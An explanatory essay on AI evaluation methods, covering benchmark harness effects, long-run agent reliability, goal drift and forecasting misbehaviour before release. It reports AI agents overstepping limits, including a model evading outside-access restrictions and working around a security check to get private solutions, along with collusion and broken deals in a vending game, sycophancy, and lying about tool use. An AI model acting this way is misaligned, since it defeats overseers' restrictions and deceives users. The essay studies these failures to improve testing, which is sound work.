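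The argument over how to run this test had started in July, when OpenAI published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had officially scored 7.8%. OpenAI found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so at each move the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

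OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products, retained reasoning and compaction. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI ran this comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

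For Astra, ARC Prize ran both versions itself, on games that it does not publish in full. Its Standard harness is the same for every provider, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and total costs for each level of reasoning effort:

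| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (nearest $1,000) | Provider Adapter cost (nearest $1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

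The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the harnesses was 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort. With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting hardly changed the score, and Astra did better with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Much of the effort in the Standard runs therefore probably went into recovering what Astra had already worked out. Someone who had only the Standard results might conclude instead that these games demand a lot of thought. Spending more on the Standard harness would not have shown otherwise, since its runs were already the more expensive ones.

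The 99.9% score is the better lower bound on what Astra can do in these games, because OpenAI's customers can use the settings that produced it. But 62.7% is the right score to compare with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because both come from the Standard harness. Many news reports compared 99.9% with 7.8%, including one by TNW, which later corrected the comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That comparison suggests a nearly thirteenfold improvement, but the improvement on the Standard harness is eightfold.

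Another reason ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness is that it believes a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games while managing its own visible notes. Astra still fell short of that. Even the 99.9% result applies only to games with fixed rules and definite goals.

### Curves, margins and repeat tests

AISI and McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish a curve of score against budget instead of a single number. A reader can then see whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. McFadyen and colleagues measure this with the slope over the last doubling,

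$$g = \frac{y(B) - y(B/2)}{\log_{10} 2},$$

where $y$ is the score in percentage points and $B$ the largest budget. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61.5% with 10 million, $g$ is 1.5/0.301, or about 5 points per tenfold increase. They treat anything below 1 as weak growth. A flat curve shows only that more tokens no longer help in that harness, so it could not have warned anyone about a toolkit like Incalmo.

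Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" to cover improvements that testers haven't found yet. The developer adds protections before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. If that level is 50% success on a set of hacking tasks and the developer acts at 40%, the 10-point buffer would have covered the 8 points that METR's year of work on GPT-4's harness added. It would not cover the 25 points that AISI thinks a larger budget might add, or the much larger gain from a toolkit that takes models from completing no attacks to completing them on nine out of ten networks.

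Without data, the size of the margin is a guess, but using no margin means guessing that nobody will find a better way to use the model. Eli and Joel, who set out in 2024 to forecast these gains for use in risk assessments, warned that their own draft contained a lot of guesswork. A developer could choose a better margin by comparing each older model's score at release with its best score a year later, in the same field, and setting a margin that would have covered most of the gains. Such data are scarce, and Gundlach and colleagues had too little to say how harnesses have improved over time. Past gains may also underestimate future ones, because newer models get more out of a large budget than older ones did.

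Fine-tuning can reveal some hidden ability directly. The tester trains a copy of the model on examples of the task, or on acting as an agent in general, then tests it again. A large jump after a little training suggests that the model was already close to having the skill. METR's 5% result for GPT-4 without this fine-tuning shows how misleading a test can be when the step is skipped. However, the check depends on the tester's access to the model. METR had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service and thought that someone with the weights might get substantially stronger results. This limitation matters most if thieves could steal the weights, because they could then fine-tune the model however they liked.

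The remaining proposal is to repeat the test on a schedule. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and every three months, to allow for progress in fine-tuning and tools. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these policies. Only the time-based rule triggers new tests of a model whose weights stay the same, because its training compute never increases.

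A repeat test should include the original harness and budget as well as the best new ones. If the score rises only with the new ones, the testers have become better at using the same model. Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and taking the best result to find a system's maximum ability, and using the harness customers will have to predict ordinary performance.

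## Agents that run for hours or days

An agent may behave differently in its tenth hour than in its first ten minutes, even if its weights and harness stay fixed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for very long periods. Its successes included disproving a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, which revealed failures that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed.

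In one case, the model had instructions to share its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on required participants to post results publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on outside access, where earlier models had given up. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve, and deliberately worked around a security check in its way. Nobody would have approved the whole sequence, although each step could look acceptable by itself.

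OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews the whole run and can stop it. To check the changes, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

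This is the developer's own account, and it contains almost no numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it monitored, how many went wrong, or what share of bad actions the safeguards caught. The replay also used the kinds of failure that had prompted the new safeguards, so it is weak evidence about other kinds. OpenAI claims that improving the model's results on the incident-derived tests led to safer behaviour in real use. This would be good evidence that the tests predict later behaviour, but OpenAI gives no figures to support it.

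A long run may fail where short ones don't simply because the agent has more chances to fail, even if the risk per step is the same. An early mistake may also lead to others, or the agent may lose track of an instruction or start pursuing a different goal. Having more chances to fail clearly played a part in OpenAI's first incident, because a ten-minute test would have ended before the model found a way out. It is harder to say whether the model had also forgotten its instruction. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs, but in this case a second instruction contradicted the first.

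### More steps, more chances

If an agent must get every step of a task right, and each step has the same chance of success independently of the others, the agent's chance of completing the task is the chance per step raised to the power of the number of steps. At 99.9% per step, an agent completes a 1,000-step task $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%, of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
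|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A short test is a poor guide to a long one, even though nothing about the agent changes during these runs. On ten-step tasks, the agents in the last two rows succeed 99% and 99.9% of the time, and a tester would need about 1,000 runs of each to tell them apart reliably. On 1,000-step tasks, the first usually fails and the second usually succeeds.

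Real agents can violate the assumption. An agent that notices and repairs its mistakes will do better than the figures in the table, and one whose mistakes cause more mistakes will do worse.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Its 50% horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon at any other success rate follows from the half-life:

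$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32.$$

So a tester who knows the 50% horizon can predict the 80% horizon.

### Why Claude Opus 4.5 missed the prediction

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on its original set of tasks. Ord's formula multiplies this by 0.32, which gives an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

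If a model's failure rate were constant over the course of a task, its 80% time horizon would be about three times shorter than its 50% horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced time horizons, found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were four to six times shorter. Opus 4.5's was almost eleven times shorter.

Some of the gap could be noise. The 95% interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the lower end would predict an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, not far from 27 minutes. Long tasks were scarce. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only 14 of the 170 tasks in the original suite were eight hours or longer, compared with 31 of 228 in the newer one.

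METR attributed the gap to Opus 4.5 doing unusually well on longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success against length. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter noted that the model completed about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. The shorter group consisted mostly of cybersecurity tasks. If these figures are right, the subject of a task sometimes mattered more than its length.

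Another possibility is that the failure rate isn't constant. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up his earlier assumption after an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task and $\lambda$ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for AI agents clustered around 0.6, and his estimate for people was 0.37.

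With this curve, the ratio of the two horizons becomes $0.32^{1/k}$. A $k$ of 0.6 gives a ratio of 0.15, which predicts 44 minutes for Opus 4.5 instead of 93. To get 27 minutes, $k$ would have to be about 0.48. But the fitted $k$ for Opus 4.5 was similar to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that the data on any single model were too noisy.

### A falling rate that may not be real

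A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the measured failure rate fall over time, even if the rate doesn't fall during any individual task. If it did fall during a task, an agent that had survived its first few hours would be unlikely to fail later.

A test might contain two equal groups of tasks, one with a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent and the other with a half-life of 1,000 minutes. The failure rate is constant within each task. The agent's average success rate falls to 80% at about 7 minutes and 50% at about 49 minutes. The ratio of these times is 0.15, which is what a $k$ of 0.6 would give. Success falls quickly at first because the agent fails most of the hard tasks, then slowly because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. Ord mentioned this problem in a footnote in 2025.

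Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gives a general proof that a Weibull curve with a fitted $k$ below 1 is compatible with failure rates that fall, stay constant or rise within every task. More data of the same kind can make the curve more precise, but can't show which of the three is happening.

Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information, because how often the runs agree shows how much the tasks differ. Suppose an agent's average success rate on tasks of a certain length is 50%. Two runs will both succeed on 25% of the tasks if every task is a coin toss, but on 50% if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Nguyen and Fithian, which found clearly large differences between tasks: 83% of the sets of repeated runs had the same result every time, compared with about 60% expected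 if the runs were independent.

Zhao then used these agreements to estimate how the failure rate changes within a task. None of the main estimates gave clear evidence that it falls. For the five leading models on METR's original suite, the estimates suggested that it rises. On the newer suite, the method could be applied to five leading models, and it suggested a rise for three of them. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, none of ten leading models showed a clear rise.

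The paper is a single-author preprint and depends on assumptions that can't be tested with its data. The most important is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are a different and harder kind of work, a "rising failure rate" doesn't measure what happens as an agent keeps working. So METR's horizons are useful for comparing models, but they don't show whether an agent is more or less reliable in its tenth hour than in its first.

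### Keeping a goal

In controlled experiments, researchers can observe the same agent throughout a run. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and the stocks forced it to choose between the two. At each step, which represented a quarter of a year, the agent received new prices and could buy and sell. It also received news articles and emails that encouraged it to pursue the other goal but never ordered it to switch.

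The researchers measured goal drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its available money into stocks that suited its goal when there was no pressure, but only 60% when there was, the drift score was 0.2. They ran each condition with 20 random seeds.

All four agents drifted over 30 steps when the prompt simply stated the goal. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was cutting emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt emphatically told them to pursue one goal and ignore the other, so a weak prompt caused part of what looked like a change of goal.

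In the next, harder experiment, the agents had to pursue profit for a while as a means to an end and then return to cutting emissions. Longer periods of profit-seeking led to more drift, and GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. Even after 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens, its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old holdings. All the agents were more likely to drift by keeping the wrong stocks than by buying them.

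When the situation stayed the same, an agent's early behaviour predicted its later behaviour well, possibly because it was copying its own earlier actions. This copying became a problem once the agent needed to do something different. A tester who watched only the profit-seeking phase would have seen obedient agents and learned little about which of them would switch back.

Arike and colleagues tested whether distance from the original instructions caused the drift. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so length alone did not explain it. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with repeated nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests the agents were imitating whatever was in their history, although most of the supporting correlations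 were not statistically significant.

At the end of some runs, the researchers also asked each agent to state its goal. GPT-4o mini usually named the wrong goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. GPT-4o mini's answers are some evidence that it was following a different goal by then, and not just pursuing the right one badly.

### Newer models and inherited drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the stock-market test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They used ten seeds per experiment and an even more explicit prompt. All the newer models stayed on goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from small fluctuations. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

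Most of the newer models were less stable when they took over a run that had already drifted. The researchers took a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps and had each newer model continue it for another 10. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently.

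In a longer version, in which agents had to switch goals after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Menon and colleagues count this as goal drift, but it differs from GPT-4o mini's mistake about what its goal was. An agent that has the right goal but leaves old decisions in place may need a reminder to undo them. GPT-5-mini behaved this way under an earlier, vaguer prompt, but stopped when told in the prompt that existing holdings counted as part of the budget.

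A short test of obedience predicted poorly which models would drift. Menon and colleagues gave the models one goal in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and a contradictory goal in the next user message, then checked which goal they followed over ten steps. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt every time, and they also resisted drift. Qwen3-235B did next best but was prone to drift. The Gemini models and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 did very badly on the short test, but resisted drift better than Qwen3-235B in several of the longer tests.

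These results come mainly from one artificial market with two opposing goals. Arike and colleagues advised against using their version to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Menon and colleagues tried a hospital triage simulation and found that the effect of an inherited history depended heavily on the setting.

### Running a vending machine

Goal drift is one way for a long run to fail. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) studied agents whose goal stayed simple but whose mistakes could build up. Each agent ran a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, fill the machine and set prices. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages and typically used about 25 million tokens. The model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save and search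 notes.

The researchers aimed for five runs per model. The table shows the average final value of the business, the value in the worst run, the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up, and the average day sales stopped for good.

| Model | Average value | Worst run | Memory full | Sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | Day 51 | Day 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | Day 52 | Day 86 |
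| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | Day 33 | Day 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | Day 57 | Day 71 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | Day 9 | Day 15 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | Day 32 | Day 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | Day 47 | Day 50 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | Day 50 | Day 65 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | Day 111 | Day 25 |

One person who tried the task for five hours ended with 844 dollars. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged more, but its runs varied widely. In its best run, it tracked its stock, calculated average daily sales and identified weekends as busier. In another, it sold nothing. Both runs used the same weights and starting instructions, so one good run was little guarantee of another.

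The bad runs often began with a trivial mistake. An agent would read that a delivery was due on a certain day and try to fill the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, the agent treated it as a crisis, although waiting a few hours would have fixed the problem. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions in ordinary text instead of using its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. A few agents recovered, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which resumed sales in one run after a long breakdown.

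Here, one error changed what the agent did at hundreds of later steps, so the chance of success at each step depended heavily on what had already happened. In the 99.9% example, by contrast, risk accumulates steadily because the chance of success is the same at every step.

Backlund and Petersson argue that full memory was not the main cause, because the day on which it filled up barely correlated with the day on which sales stopped (0.167). The correlation rises to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose average and worst results are identical and may come from a single run. Even the higher figure would not show that full memory causes breakdowns, since some agents get through more days per message and would reach both points later. Changing the memory size directly gives better evidence. GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000, so giving an agent more of its own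 history does not reliably prevent breakdowns.

The models in that table are now old, and Andon Labs, which made the test, has since released a harder version. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, it covers a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. A talk listed by AI Engineer (2026) puts the new version at 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the same slide.

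In a competitive version, three newer models ran rival machines and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, so its early messages were a poor guide to its later prices. These balances are not comparable with those in the table because the rules changed and the agents competed for the same customers.

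A final balance also can't show when an agent went wrong. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with several vending sites, criticises outcome-only scores for this and examines performance over time as well. The daily sales in the original Vending-Bench are more useful for predicting late behaviour than the single score in its successor.

### Testing the end of a run

Long runs are expensive, so testers have an incentive to stop early. But they can sometimes test late behaviour without running everything that comes before it. Menon and colleagues, for example, gave each model 30 steps of existing history and tested it for 10 more. OpenAI's replays of past incidents use a similar idea.

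Menon and colleagues deliberately chose a history in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Their results show what happens when a model inherits such a history, but not how often a model would produce one itself. To estimate that, a tester would need a representative sample of long runs, including uneventful ones. The tester would also need to update the sample when the model changed, because the new model might never get into the same situations as the old one.

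A test of whether accuracy falls over many turns has to control for difficulty, because later steps in a real task are often harder than earlier ones. The 20-reply ChatGPT conversations about delusions have a similar problem, since the user's messages changed along the way. A cleaner test would repeat steps of equal difficulty and count the errors at each position. If errors are as common at step 900 as at step 9, longer runs fail more often only because they have more steps.

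Zhao suggests running the same task many times at each of several lengths, and deliberately inserting an error in some runs. If the agent stays accurate with a clean history but gets steadily worse after an inserted error, mistakes are causing more mistakes. A tester could also remind the agent of its original instructions at a late step. If this restores the right behaviour, the agent had probably lost track of an instruction. If the agent repeats the instruction correctly but still acts against it, forgetting is not the explanation.

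## Forecasting a new model's misbehaviour from past conversations

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

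Before release, the update's results on OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the experienced staff who tried it said it felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have backed up this impression, and it decided to launch based on the user trial.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, and OpenAI believes such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The trial relied partly on the same kind of ratings, so sycophancy could raise the score. The trial may well have predicted how many people would click thumbs-up after release, but it could not predict sycophancy because nobody was measuring it.

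### Replaying conversations with the new model

OpenAI has since developed a method called deployment simulation, which starts from what people ordinarily ask ChatGPT. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes it. The researchers pick random points in recent conversations where a user has just sent a message. They delete the old model's reply and everything after it, then have the new model write a reply instead.

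Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip, corrected the dates and then asked for the cheapest train. The replay keeps the user's three messages and GPT-5.2's first two replies, and GPT-5.4 writes the third. If GPT-5.4 invents a search result, a grader (another language model with written instructions) counts one case of lying about tools. The share of GPT-5.4's replies with that fault, across all the replayed conversations, is the forecast for its behaviour after release. The researchers freeze the forecasts and the graders' instructions before release, then run the same graders on GPT-5.4's real replies afterwards.

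Graders count only the kinds of misbehaviour they are told to look for, which was the problem in April 2025. The method therefore includes an automated audit that searches the new replies for other kinds.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before answering. The graders tracked 20 misbehaviours. Eleven were types of forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The data excluded business accounts, temporary chats, outside programs, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models, so the results may not apply in those cases.

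The new model also writes only one reply in each replay, so all the earlier replies come from the old model and the user never reacts to the new one. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments but saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

### Predicting whether misbehaviour will rise or fall

OpenAI's existing release tests include "challenging prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. These tests covered nine of the 20 misbehaviours, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the rate in real traffic changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these 13 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Across all the tracked misbehaviours, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

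The gap between 92% and 54% depends partly on how one treats ties. No model failed any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change for all three releases, which Williams and colleagues counted as three misses. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7.

Only 4 of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but a forum summary of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* presents the 92% as a finding of the GPT-5.4 study. The key points of The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* do the same and also omit that the figure covers only large changes. For changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases, no better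 than the challenging prompts, which were right in 9.

Before a launch, a developer doesn't know which rates will change a lot and has only the predicted changes to go on. In the same 27 comparisons, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of them (83%). This is lower than the 92%, but it is still good and is closer to what a developer needs to know. The predicted sizes were less reliable. For GPT-5.2, the simulation predicted that unsafe replies about self-harm would become 5.6 times rarer, but they became only 1.1 times rarer.

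### What the correlation of 0.91 is worth

Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model release, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But in GPT-5.4's traffic, the most common misbehaviour was almost 150 times as frequent as the rarest, and a spread that wide produces a high correlation almost by itself.

The published rates for GPT-5.4 allow a direct comparison with the no-change baseline. The forecast's correlation with the outcome was 0.88, and simply copying GPT-5.2's rates would have given 0.87. The median multiplicative error was about 1.5 for both. Here are nine of the 20 misbehaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies:

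| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Forecast's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Lies about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
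| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |
| Encourages emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Asks for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast implied that the rate would fall to a sixth of GPT-5.2's actual rate, but it tripled. The rate of lying about tools also tripled, but the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. Studying GPT-5.2's own rates would not have revealed this increase in advance.

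For GPT-5.4, the correlation between predicted and actual changes is about 0.4 across all 20 misbehaviours, and about 0.7 without calculator hacking. Both figures are probably slightly too high, because the predicted and actual changes are calculated from the same measured GPT-5.2 rate, so any error in that rate shifts both in the same direction. The simulation therefore provides some information about what will change, but one badly wrong prediction can greatly lower the correlation.

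The simulation also got the direction of change wrong for the misbehaviours closest to the GPT-4o failure. It predicted slightly less encouragement of emotional reliance than GPT-5.2 had shown, but the actual rate was 2.5 times GPT-5.2's. It predicted that replies reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs would fall slightly, from 3.5 to 3.1 per 100,000, but the rate rose to 5.2.

### The test against no change

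Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat the no-change baseline. They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a misbehaviour occurs in $K$ of $N$ replies and the forecast rate is $p$, the penalty per reply is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

For calculator hacking, this comes to about 388 points per 100,000 replies for the forecast and 332 for the baseline, so the forecast was worse by 56 points. The formula gives common misbehaviours more weight than rare ones. The forecast was better than the baseline by 97 points on lying about tools and worse by 100 on false statements of fact. These two misbehaviours and calculator hacking largely determined the overall result.

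The simulation's forecast did better than the no-change baseline on 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average penalty was slightly worse. A test that randomly swapped the winner and loser for each misbehaviour gave p = 0.66, which is no evidence of an advantage. OpenAI's public announcement, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), mentions the baseline only for large changes, where the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of 11 misbehaviours. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change has to be wrong wherever the rate changed a lot. The simulation had the smaller error for only 3 of the 9 misbehaviours whose rates changed little, though that comparison favours the baseline.

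The timing of the forecasts also complicates the result. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and they registered new forecasts on April 20, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes. One had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and the other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2 a rate of 74 instead of 267.7 for false statements of fact. The p-values changed at each stage:

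| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts were made without knowledge of the outcomes, but they came too late to inform the decision to release GPT-5.4. The forecasts available at the time of that decision had no statistically reliable advantage over either alternative. Williams and colleagues report these limitations and say that the final result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation.

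The challenging prompts were also at a disadvantage in this test. Their failure rates are far higher than those in ordinary traffic, so the researchers had to convert them. For each misbehaviour they fitted

$$\ln(\text{rate in traffic}) = \alpha \ln(\text{failure rate on the prompts}) + \beta$$

to the three earlier models. Fitting two unknowns to three points is fragile. GPT-5.4 failed none of the challenging prompts about non-violent crime, and the formula turned this into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, when the actual rate was 11.4. The prompts may still be good at finding out how a model behaves under pressure, which is what OpenAI made them for.

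### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated setting differs from the real one, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 had its own traffic and then ran the simulation again on openings from those conversations. The ratio of the actual rate to the forecast then splits into two factors:

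$$\frac{\text{actual}}{\text{forecast}} = \frac{\text{actual}}{\text{second simulation}} \times \frac{\text{second simulation}}{\text{forecast}}.$$

Suppose the forecast was 10 cases per 100,000, the second simulation gave 20 and real traffic gave 60. Changed conversations account for a factor of 2 and the unrealistic setting for a factor of 3, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 6. If real traffic had given 10, the two errors would have cancelled, and the forecast would have matched real traffic despite both.

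For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the setting. With a perfect setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from ChatGPT's own, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, forecasts for later models should improve considerably, but new forecasts are needed to confirm this.

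Changes in users' conversations may become a bigger problem when a new model gains an ability its predecessor lacked. The releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 were fairly similar products, but if a new version could book flights, conversation openings taken from the old version's traffic would include few booking requests.

Rates also change after release. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates within each of the earlier deployments and found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more within one deployment than from one model to the next. The misbehaviours that varied most did so mainly between models. OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, so users are not the only source of the weekly variation. This variation is a reason to replay the most recent conversations, which the study did not do. The "actual" rates for GPT-5.4 come from two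 weeks in March 2026, so they may not describe the model in May.

### Finding new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not been looking for it. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment and found the problem, so the audit would have given a warning before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

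For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers had predicted that any new kind would occur in at most about 1 in 35,000 replies. Misbehaviour at that rate should appear about 20 times in 700,000 conversations, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times. This reasoning holds only if the audit never misses a kind that appears at least 10 times, which nobody has shown. OpenAI says its simulations can detect misbehaviour only down to a rate of about 1 in 200,000 messages, and rarer kinds need other methods.

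### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

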